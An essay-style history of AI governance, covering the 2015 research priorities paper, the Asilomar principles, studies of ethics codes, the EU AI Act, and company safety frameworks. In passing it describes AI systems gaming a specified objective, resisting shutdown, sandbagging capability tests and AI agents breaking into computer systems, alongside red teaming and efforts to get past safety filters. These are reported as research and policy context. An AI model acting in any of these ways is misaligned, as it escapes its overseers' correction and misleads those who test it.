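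*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave many examples of research toward that goal. AAAI's magazine first printed the paper in 2015 and also ran the open letter as a *Letter to the Editor*. Two members of the Future of Life Institute contributed heavily to the paper's first draft, and many of the people at the Puerto Rico meeting commented on it. The Future of Humanity Institute confirms that the letter and the paper reflected many of the priorities discussed at the meeting.

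For the short term, Russell and colleagues suggested research on economics, such as which jobs machines would take over first, and on law, such as who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. They divided the technical work into four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity means making sure that a system with those properties does not still behave in unwanted ways.
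- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

The distinction between the first two is important for anyone who hopes to write rules about safe AI. A proof about an AI system has the form:

if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

The system can still do harm even if the proof is correct, because the assumption φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirement. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up. The owner should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can establish that ψ is the right requirement, since nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial". Hibbard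 had complained in 2003 that the Singularity Institute's guidelines used such words without defining them, and in 2015 some of the field's leading researchers listed the same gap as an open problem.

The long-term half of the paper brought the AGI community's problems into a mainstream AI magazine. One was how to verify a system that repeatedly modifies itself, which MIRI had been working on. Another was how to build a system that lets people switch it off, despite the self-protective tendency Omohundro had described. Russell and colleagues also suggested research on "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly in less controlled surroundings, an idea much closer to the biologists' laboratory containment than anything in the AAAI panel's report.

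### Why a research agenda was easier to agree on than rules

Autonomous weapons show the difference between agreeing on research questions and agreeing on rules. Russell and colleagues asked whether such weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough to ban them, and whether a ban would be enforceable. A campaigner for a ban and an engineer with a military contract could both agree that these were good questions. Anyone writing a rule would have had to answer them, and one of the two would probably then have refused to sign.

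"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also did not assume that AGI was close. It argued that a modest investment in safety research made sense if the probability of AGI was merely non-negligible, just as people insure their homes against fires they do not expect. Its example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a convincing argument for funding research, but a much less convincing one for stopping a profitable project, because most people would want better evidence before doing that.

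Signing had very few downsides for researchers. Russell and colleagues stressed that their list was not exhaustive, so people could ignore the items they thought were silly, and any new money for safety research was likely to go to people like the signatories. Some critics still called the agenda "anti-AI", a description its authors vigorously contested. A list of restrictions would surely have attracted more of that criticism.

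"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) listed possible criteria for judging AI policies, including whether anyone could verify compliance, whether the policy was enforceable, and whether it could adapt as circumstances changed. The principles that the Future of Life Institute published two years later do badly on all three.

### What one grant produced

During the conference Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on AI safety, and other donors later gave more. Wallach, Russell and Selman applied for one of the grants through the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute. Wallach used it to bring in the people he thought had been missing in Puerto Rico. Gary Marchant, who worked on the governance of new technologies, joined the three as a fourth chair.

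The Hastings Center held three two-day workshops, starting in autumn 2015, with 20 to 25 people at each. Participants knew the experts in their own field but were often unaware that another field was working on a similar problem. Researchers in machine ethics, for instance, had spent more than a decade on how to make robots take ethical considerations into account, while AI researchers had more recently proposed "value alignment", or giving advanced AI goals that match people's own. The workshops got the two groups to discuss working together.

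The organisers made three recommendations. They wanted universities to train more people across AI, social science and ethics, and funders to pay for detailed studies of AI in one industry at a time, beginning with health care. They also wanted governments, companies and laboratories to hold an international congress by November 2019 to start setting up a permanent way to monitor AI development and find gaps in oversight. A first planning meeting took place in New York in September 2018. The organisers thought some laws were necessary, but preferred technical solutions, standards and company procedures where those were enough.

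Wallach and colleagues thought the workshops' main result was their "seminal role" in creating a worldwide community of people working on AI safety and ethics, though they admitted that this role was impossible to measure. Their account is plausible, since many participants became prominent in that community, but the same people might have met anyway as interest in AI grew. The grant certainly paid for useful conversations between fields, but these did not require any laboratory to change what it did.

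### How the participants drafted the Asilomar principles

The second conference took place at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017. The Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* puts attendance at more than 100. Blue and Hogan give a figure of over 1,000, which is hard to believe for an invitation-only workshop.

This time the organisers prepared a draft in advance. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the institute reviewed existing reports on AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology. The organisers looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of principles. They then surveyed the participants, asked them for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily before the meeting.

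At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and wrote detailed comments. They added several new principles, improved others, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported.

The 90 per cent rule gave objectors much more power than they had in 1975. At a meeting of a little over 100 people, about a dozen could block any sentence. When a group had written strict and loose versions of the same idea, the loose one was more likely to pass, because fewer people would see it as a threat to their work. The rule therefore made the final list good evidence of what the participants agreed on, but it also discouraged precise wording.

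Participants acknowledged that the principles were vague. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told the technology news site Gizmodo that they were trying to set standards in "a field that has no cohesive identity". He said people had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values were. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, saw the vagueness as an advantage. He hoped people would interpret the first principle, on creating beneficial intelligence, in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their work.

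### The 23 principles and their signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sorts the principles into three groups.

| Group | Principles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1–5 | Beneficial goals, funding for safety research, links with policymakers, a cooperative research culture, avoiding races |
| Ethics and values | 6–18 | Safety, explanations for harm and for court decisions, responsibility, human values, privacy, shared benefits, human control, autonomous weapons |
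| Longer-term issues | 19–23 | Caution about limits on AI, planning for profound change and catastrophic risks, self-improving systems, superintelligence for the common good |

By 31 January 2017 more than 1,500 people had signed, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). Gizmodo soon reported nearly 2,300 signatures, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. The total later reached 5,720, about half as many as signed the 2015 letter, and 1,797 of the signatories were researchers. Stephen Hawking and Musk were among the best-known people to sign.

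The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many AI projects the principles affected. Anyone could sign on the institute's website, and more than two-thirds of the signatories were not AI or robotics researchers. Those who worked for AI companies could sign without committing their employers to anything.

In 2018 the legislature of California, where many of the largest AI companies are based, passed a resolution, ACR 215, in support of the 23 principles. The resolution created no duties or penalties, so companies remained free to ignore the principles.

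### Testing four of the principles

Four of the 23 principles cover issues that have become much more pressing since 2017. Only one of the four has enough public evidence for a reasonably clear judgement of whether signatories have kept it.

The Capability Caution principle asks people to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus on them. Anyone could check for a breach, since it would be a public statement. A signatory would break the principle by declaring that no machine will ever match a human scientist, but not by predicting that today's language models will soon stop improving, because that is a claim about one method. Few people foresaw AI's recent progress, which supports the principle's caution.

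Signatories disagreed even about what this principle meant. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that scientists should not make unjustified assumptions but was bothered by what he saw as a hint that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Yampolskiy took the principle to mean that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Weld's complaint is partly fair, since the principle warns against underestimating AI but not against overestimating it. But it gives no date, so someone who expects superhuman AI in a century can still follow it.

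Race Avoidance is harder to apply. It reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A company would obviously breach it by skipping a safety test it had agreed with its rivals to run, so that it could release a product first, but in 2017 the companies had no such agreed tests. A company might also breach it by refusing to cooperate at all, but outsiders rarely know what rival companies discuss. Aguirre thought the Partnership on AI, a new organisation that several large companies had joined, might make sharing information worthwhile despite the competitive disadvantage.

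Six years later the institute was warning of a "dangerous race" between AI laboratories, so the principle had not achieved its aim. The race alone does not show which signatories broke the principle. Musk added a competitor when he founded xAI in 2023, but he broke the principle only if xAI cut corners on safety or refused to cooperate with others to prevent such corner-cutting. Similarly, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that OpenAI had not isolated its models well enough, but an outsider would need to see the company's internal decisions to know whether competition was the reason.

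Most of the 23 principles use the word "should", but the drafters chose stronger language for the one on recursive self-improvement. Under it, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". A laboratory that let such a system run unsupervised on computers connected to the internet would clearly violate this principle. In less extreme cases, people would have to argue about what "strict" means because the drafters, unlike the biologists, listed no specific precautions.

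The word "designed" creates a bigger problem. By 2026 AI companies were using their models to help write the software for later models, which could speed up AI development in the way the drafters feared. But these models are general-purpose products that also write emails and plan holidays, so a company can say it never designed a self-improving system. It is therefore unclear whether the principle applies to the signatories who work at these companies. A requirement could avoid this dispute by naming a specific activity. For example, it could forbid a model to change its successor's training until a person outside the project has reviewed the change.

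The fourth principle, Shared Benefit, is almost impossible to break. "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible" contains no measure of benefit, and a company can always claim that reaching more people was not possible. Its managers could rightly cite the many people who use chatbots without paying, even if a critic was also right that the same chatbots had cost workers income. Anyone judging whether a signatory was helping would first have to choose a measure, such as the price of access in poor countries or the share of profits that goes to the public. Bengio offered a practical reason to care about the related principle on shared prosperity. He thought people were more likely to misuse AI in a violent and unequal society, so spreading the gains was part of making AI safe.

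### The dispute over borrowing Asilomar's name

Blue and Hogan mainly object that the institute invited a select group and let them define the problem for everybody else. The biologists had done the same in 1975, as Stilgoe also points out in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*. But most of the researchers who led that meeting worked for publicly funded institutions, while many of the people behind the AI principles had money or careers invested in AI. Berg warned in 2008 that scientists needed to act early and together with the public, because once corporate researchers dominated a field it would "simply be too late".

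Gizmodo noted that the AI principles included no way to enforce or update them and no call for government oversight, so developers could violate them without consequences. Holding the 2017 meeting at Asilomar invited comparison with the famously successful 1975 conference there on recombinant DNA, but the institute had no equivalent of the NIH to turn its text into binding rules.

Blue and Hogan also argue, less convincingly, that the principles divert attention from the harm AI already does towards speculation about the distant future. Only five of the 23 principles are in the longer-term group, and the largest group includes privacy, court decisions and weapons. They are more persuasive when they complain that several prominent critics of the AI industry, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker, did not attend. They also point out that the privacy principle covers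 the data people generate but not the data that others collect about them, an omission that a surveillance researcher might well have caught.

Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, found another omission. Two of the principles call for transparency, one about why an AI system caused harm and the other about decisions in court. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) called them much too narrow, because many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice. People cannot ask for an explanation of harm they do not know about. Hibbard wanted developers to be open about what their systems were for and how they worked.

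Aguirre said the organisers hoped to involve a very diverse group of people, but also wanted to ground the process in the knowledge of the developers who understood what AI could do and where it was heading. The institute still defends "invite-only conferences" on its page about the *Asilomar AI Principles*, where it says that meetings of experts can significantly improve common understanding. It also opened an online forum, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, where anyone could disagree politely, but only after the participants had voted on the principles. There was no procedure for turning a good comment into an amendment.

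Lin defended the lack of enforcement by arguing that norms can shape behaviour without legal penalties. He gave the example of the United States, which had never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but followed it anyway for fear of global condemnation. That example is weaker now, since the US government agreed in 2024 to supply such mines to Ukraine. Other countries can also easily recognise and condemn the use of landmines, whereas nobody can be sure which companies have failed to "actively cooperate" on safety.

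The organisers were right that useful guidelines needed the involvement of the people who build AI, and a looser meeting might have produced nothing. They had no good answer on how to enforce the guidelines, and the institute has since moved closer to its critics' view. In February 2026 Tegmark said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to act, according to the Future of Life Institute.

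The institute had already made a more specific request in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. In an open letter, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted the Asilomar principle about planning for advanced AI with commensurate care, and complained that nobody was doing so. According to Blue and Hogan, Gebru and three other researchers replied that the letter exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies' responsibility for them. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, more than five times as many as the principles, but no leading laboratory agreed to the pause.

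## Whether written principles change what developers do

The Asilomar list was one of dozens that companies, governments and professional bodies published in the late 2010s. The Partnership on AI, whose members included Google, Facebook and IBM, issued a short set of tenets in 2016. That year IEEE, the engineering society, released a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and in May 2019 the OECD adopted principles agreed by governments. The documents varied widely in length. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), which compared 21 of the best-known ones, counted 75 words in Microsoft's list and more than 108,000 in the 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

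### What 84 documents had in common

The best-known count of AI principles is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They started from four web pages that collected links to guidelines, ran six Google searches and checked results up to the 200th, then checked the references of every document they had found. By 23 April 2019 they had 84 documents, including the UK Principles of Robotics and the Asilomar AI Principles. The OECD adopted its principles a month later, too late to be included. The search covered only five European languages, so it missed documents that existed only in Chinese or Japanese.

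One researcher labelled every relevant passage in the 84 documents, and 1,180 of the labels concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those labels into eleven themes. No theme appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

| Theme | Documents (of 84) | What their authors disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Whether to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or who is responsible for it |
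| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether fairness means unbiased data, a right to appeal against decisions or a share in AI's benefits |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Whether AI must never cause harm, or whether people may accept some harm after weighing the risks |
| Responsibility | 60 | Whether developers, designers, institutions or even the AI itself should answer for harm |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to protect it through technical design, more research or new laws |

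The agreement is partly a product of how the principles were sorted into themes. A company that promises to check its data for bias and a trade union that wants workers to share in AI's profits may both count as supporting justice and fairness, although neither has accepted the other's demand. Jobin and colleagues gave safety no theme of its own and placed it under non-maleficence, where most authors understood harm as discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. Hagendorff wrongly stated that none of his 21 documents discussed existential threats from AI, though they included the Asilomar principles, which call for planning against catastrophic risks.

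Some of the disagreements were about enforcement. To make AI more transparent, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A company that builds a tool to explain its model's decisions can honestly say that it supports transparency and still refuse an audit.

Other recommendations conflicted even when everyone meant well. Collecting larger and more varied data can make a system less biased, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. The documents gave developers little help in choosing between conflicting recommendations.

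Few of the documents were written for developers in general. Jobin and colleagues found 24 addressed to the issuer's own members or employees, but only three to developers or designers elsewhere and one to researchers. Another 13 did not specify an audience.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work in computing, has had a code of ethics since 1972. The ACM says the code is meant as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals recruited for having at least five years' experience.

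Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture. Everyone then read eleven scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. One scenario, modelled on a lawsuit between the self-driving car company Waymo and Uber, asked whether to copy the employer's code to a personal hard drive to work at home. Another resembled Volkswagen's use of software that cheated on emissions tests.

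The researchers compared the two groups' answers separately for each scenario and corrected for the risk that one of the eleven comparisons would look significant by chance. They found no significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The result was the same when they left out students who had barely looked at the code.

This is reasonable evidence that showing developers a code just before they decide does not change their answers dramatically. The groups were small, so a moderate effect is still possible. In the scenario about a responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose one particular answer, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but so could a real effect. In the Waymo scenario, the code could hardly have improved the students' answers, because only one of the 63 chose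 to take the company's source code home.

The comparison group also received a reminder to behave ethically, so the experiment tested whether the ACM code worked better than a general appeal to good standards, not whether a code is better than nothing. It also measured only what people said they would do at an imaginary company. A code might still work through training, or by giving a manager grounds to discipline someone, and the questionnaire could not measure either effect.

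Critics of AI principles have claimed more than this. Hagendorff took the finding to show that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change professionals' behaviour. Munn, in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), wrote that developers "did not alter their established ways of working", although the researchers had not observed developers at work. Murphy-Hill was more careful, telling his university's news service that the team had been "unable to find any effect" (NC State, 2018). Earlier experiments in other fields are more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

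Another of their results suggests that a vivid example of what happened to another company may be more persuasive than a general rule. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them was willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to hear about the scandal, so the students who knew about it may simply have been more interested in ethics.

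### What developers have reported since

Researchers have rarely followed up with experiments. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published up to August 2025. Only two used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. Most of the newer evidence therefore consists of developers describing their own work, and they may exaggerate how responsible they are. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have some interest in making the industry look better, though they report many failures.

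Deng and colleagues found that developers had become much more aware of ethical problems. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never considered fairness relevant to their work. Those who tested for bias usually did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal, and some companies had told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Since 2023, more developers have described established procedures for testing fairness, and some companies assess staff partly on how well they document their models.

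Written principles may have had some influence on developers. The clearest evidence comes from Australia, where developers traced their awareness of AI ethics to principles the government had published. In Europe, however, developers more often mentioned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Privacy consistently came first in four surveys that compared how developers ranked different concerns, yet it was only fifth among the themes in the 84 documents, well behind transparency. If principles were the main influence on developers, transparency should have ranked higher in the surveys. Privacy more likely came first because companies can be fined over it, although developers may also find it easier to understand.

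Developers who know about ethical principles may still lack the time or skill to apply them. In finance, recruitment and health care, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51 for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*. They concluded that companies were not applying ethical guidelines well enough in day-to-day work. Munn cites earlier interviews at five companies, in which everyone agreed that ethics was important but said their own development work did not take it into account.

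In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question whether developers are failing to apply principles they already have. They interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI for detecting human trafficking and supporting its victims. These people hardly need to be told to prevent harm. But police investigators tend to look for evidence of a crime, whereas support organisations worry more about survivors' safety, so the two groups notice different problems.

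Many of the important choices also look purely technical. A developer has to decide which features of an online advertisement suggest trafficking, and some features now in use also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A system that relies on them may expose sex workers to police surveillance. A developer who sees the choice of features as a question about data quality may never think to consult an ethics document. Fourteen interviews in an unusual field can't show how common this problem is, but it could arise wherever developers use one thing as a stand-in for another. A more useful guideline would tell them when to stop and ask the people affected.

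### The argument that principles are useless

Munn argues that AI principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because companies can define words such as "fairness" and "sustainability" to suit themselves. He notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI as a way to be sustainable. They are isolated because computing degrees and technology companies pay little attention to ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to check its projects against its AI principles, but gave it no power to stop any project. For *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020), Haas and Gießler collected more than 160 guidelines and found adequate enforcement mechanisms in only a fraction.

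Munn is right about most of the documents, but drafters can fix vagueness. For example, two sensible measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose an illness is more common in one group of patients than in another, and no test predicts it perfectly. In general, a system cannot both give equally reliable risk scores for the two groups and make errors at the same rate in each. A developer told only to "be fair" would not know which to choose. A guideline could instead require the developer to pick a measure, publish the choice and explain it. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had picked one, though people would still argue about the choice.

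Hagendorff gives an existing example, the standard datasheet that Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed for AI training data. It states why and how the data was collected and what it contains, so a developer can fill it in without first deciding what justice means.

Hagendorff's more serious charge is that principles help companies avoid regulation. He argues that publishing guidelines suggests to legislators that the industry can govern itself, and that membership of the Partnership on AI lets companies look committed whenever someone proposes a law. Munn adds that the Partnership's recommendations have consistently matched its corporate members' interests. The motive is plausible, since the biologists of 1975 also hoped to avoid strict regulation. It is much harder to establish whether guidelines had this effect, because nobody can know what laws legislators would otherwise have passed,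 though principles did not prevent regulation in Europe.

Defenders of principles reply that employees can cite them when refusing a task, which McNamara and colleagues list among the benefits of a code. The best-known refusal in the industry provides only weak support for this. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Google published its AI principles only afterwards, so the protesters could not have relied on them. They did appeal to the company's old motto, "Don't be evil", which is very vague. It probably helped that the motto was Google's own, but the company also had to worry about losing staff it could not easily replace.

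Principles also give other people a shared vocabulary, which is a modest achievement, but one that people who write laws need too. IEEE used *Ethically Aligned Design* as the starting point for several technical standards, as BSI had done with the UK Principles of Robotics. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) based an experiment on the eleven themes counted by Jobin and colleagues, asking people to choose between AI systems that followed different ones.

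### How "human oversight" entered EU law

The phrase "human oversight" can be traced from a set of principles to a binding text. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements was "human agency and oversight". Although called a requirement, this was mostly a principle in the sense used here, because the group left developers to decide how much oversight a system needed.

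The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, names the 2019 guidelines in its preamble and lists all seven of their principles. The Commission that appointed the group behind the guidelines also drafted the law. Article 14 of the Act is titled "Human oversight", which matches the guidelines' wording, but this is weak evidence by itself because Hagendorff found human oversight, control or auditing in 12 of the 21 documents he reviewed.

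The legislators made the idea much more specific. Article 14 will require developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. When a system identifies someone from their face or another physical feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An inspector could check whether two people had confirmed a match, but the 2019 wording contained no requirement specific enough to check in this way.

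The expert group was writing for an institution that could propose laws, an advantage that most groups that write AI principles lack. The Partnership on AI, for example, could offer its tenets only to companies that were free to ignore them.

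## Safety frameworks written by AI companies

In September 2023 Anthropic, the AI company Dario Amodei co-founded, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own models. It was the first safety framework, a policy that ties a company's safeguards to what its models can do in tests. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and legislators have drawn on them.

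Most lists of AI principles were never adopted. A company that writes rules for itself doesn't have to persuade anyone else to adopt them, but it can also rewrite them when they become hard to follow. In 2026 Anthropic removed the most demanding promise in its policy, while OpenAI delayed its most capable model partly because of a threshold in its own policy.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

Four months before Anthropic published its policy, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked experts what companies trying to build AGI should do to reduce the risks. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and elsewhere, and 51 replied. The survey had 50 statements, 20 of them optional, which respondents rated from −2 (strongly disagree)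 to 2 (strongly agree).

The mean rating was 1.39. A majority of respondents supported all but one of the practices, and on average 85.2 per cent agreed with each statement. Several practices each had 98 per cent agreement, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks before release, letting third parties audit models, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

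Respondents who worked at the companies agreed with the statements more strongly (1.54 on average) than those in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). This is encouraging, since company staff would have to carry out the practices. However, Schuett and colleagues had picked people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so the survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The statements were also mostly principles, so someone could support third-party audits without accepting any particular auditor or agreeing that a failed audit should stop a release.

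Practices that involved rivals were among the least supported. Notifying other laboratories before releasing a powerful model scored 0.4, and letting other laboratories scrutinise a model scored 0.7. Respondents were also lukewarm about avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6). The experts largely agreed on what each company should do alone, but much less on how companies should restrain one another. Anthropic later cited its competitors' lack of restraint as its main reason for weakening its policy.

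### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which are public promises that no law enforces. They included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Nine more companies joined later.

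In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

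A zero means that the public had no evidence the company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company's weights were easy to steal, because a company may have good security and not disclose it. The high scores do not prove good security either, since they depend on companies' accounts of their own work.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework, state the level at which it considered a risk intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but the other commitments are much harder to check because each company chose its own limits and tests.

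### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes each step in some detail, starting with how the company chooses which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if AI could plausibly cause severe harm, OpenAI can measure the relevant ability, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to repair. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

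It then sets two capability thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

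OpenAI checks whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing a version that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools. This comes closer to showing what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI runs automated tests first. If the model scores above a preset level, it may have reached the threshold, and OpenAI can then ask human experts for slower studies. It treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

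A High model needs strong security during development and, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each with safeguards, and report how well the safeguards work.

This is close to what the biologists did in 1975, when they matched containment to the estimated risk of an experiment. Biologists could usually find the right level by looking up the kind of organism involved, but an AI company has to test each new model, and the model may do worse in a test than it could in real use. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and still treats it as a research problem.

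Some thresholds are hard to measure even with an honest model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model could cross it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress became twice as fast as before, and if automation could plausibly explain much of the change. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient:

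one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power

two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Progress has doubled in speed if the 81-fold increase happens in a single year. Checking this requires estimating how efficient the algorithms have become and how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from extra staff or money. Well-informed people could easily disagree about both estimates.

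### Who decides

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and appoints the group's members. Under the framework, the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework follow the same process, in which the group recommends and the company's leadership decides.

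Anthropic's policy has more outside checks, although the company still writes the text and judges its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who had questioned the Singularity Institute's staff about their plans in 2011, led work on the February 2026 version. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and an outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that a model adds little to the risk other companies have already created, its report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

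Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and internal councils at Google review the company's response when a model reaches one. At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough either work for the company that wants to sell it or sit on its governing bodies, whereas NIH did not profit from the experiments it could refuse to fund.

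OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI added this clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the new version, with some praising OpenAI for publishing it at all. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm what the competitor has done, announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even so, a company that expects its rivals to be careless has less reason to prepare expensive safeguards. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could cite another's release to justify lowering its standards.

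### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised the public that the company would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

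Anthropic also thought its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. This criticism is convincing, and it applies to any safety framework in which the company does its own measuring.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including filters on what the model will answer. But it moved a much higher security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, into its recommendations for the industry. It also stopped mentioning, without explanation, cyber operations, which earlier versions had named as a capability under assessment. That looks like a poor choice in hindsight, since the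 worst known incidents of 2026 involved AI agents breaking into computer systems.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, in which it estimates the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments.

One of those goals was specific enough to be a requirement. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its own filters on chemical and biological weapons that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026. The company made the comparison itself, so outsiders can see that it met the deadline but have to trust it about the result.

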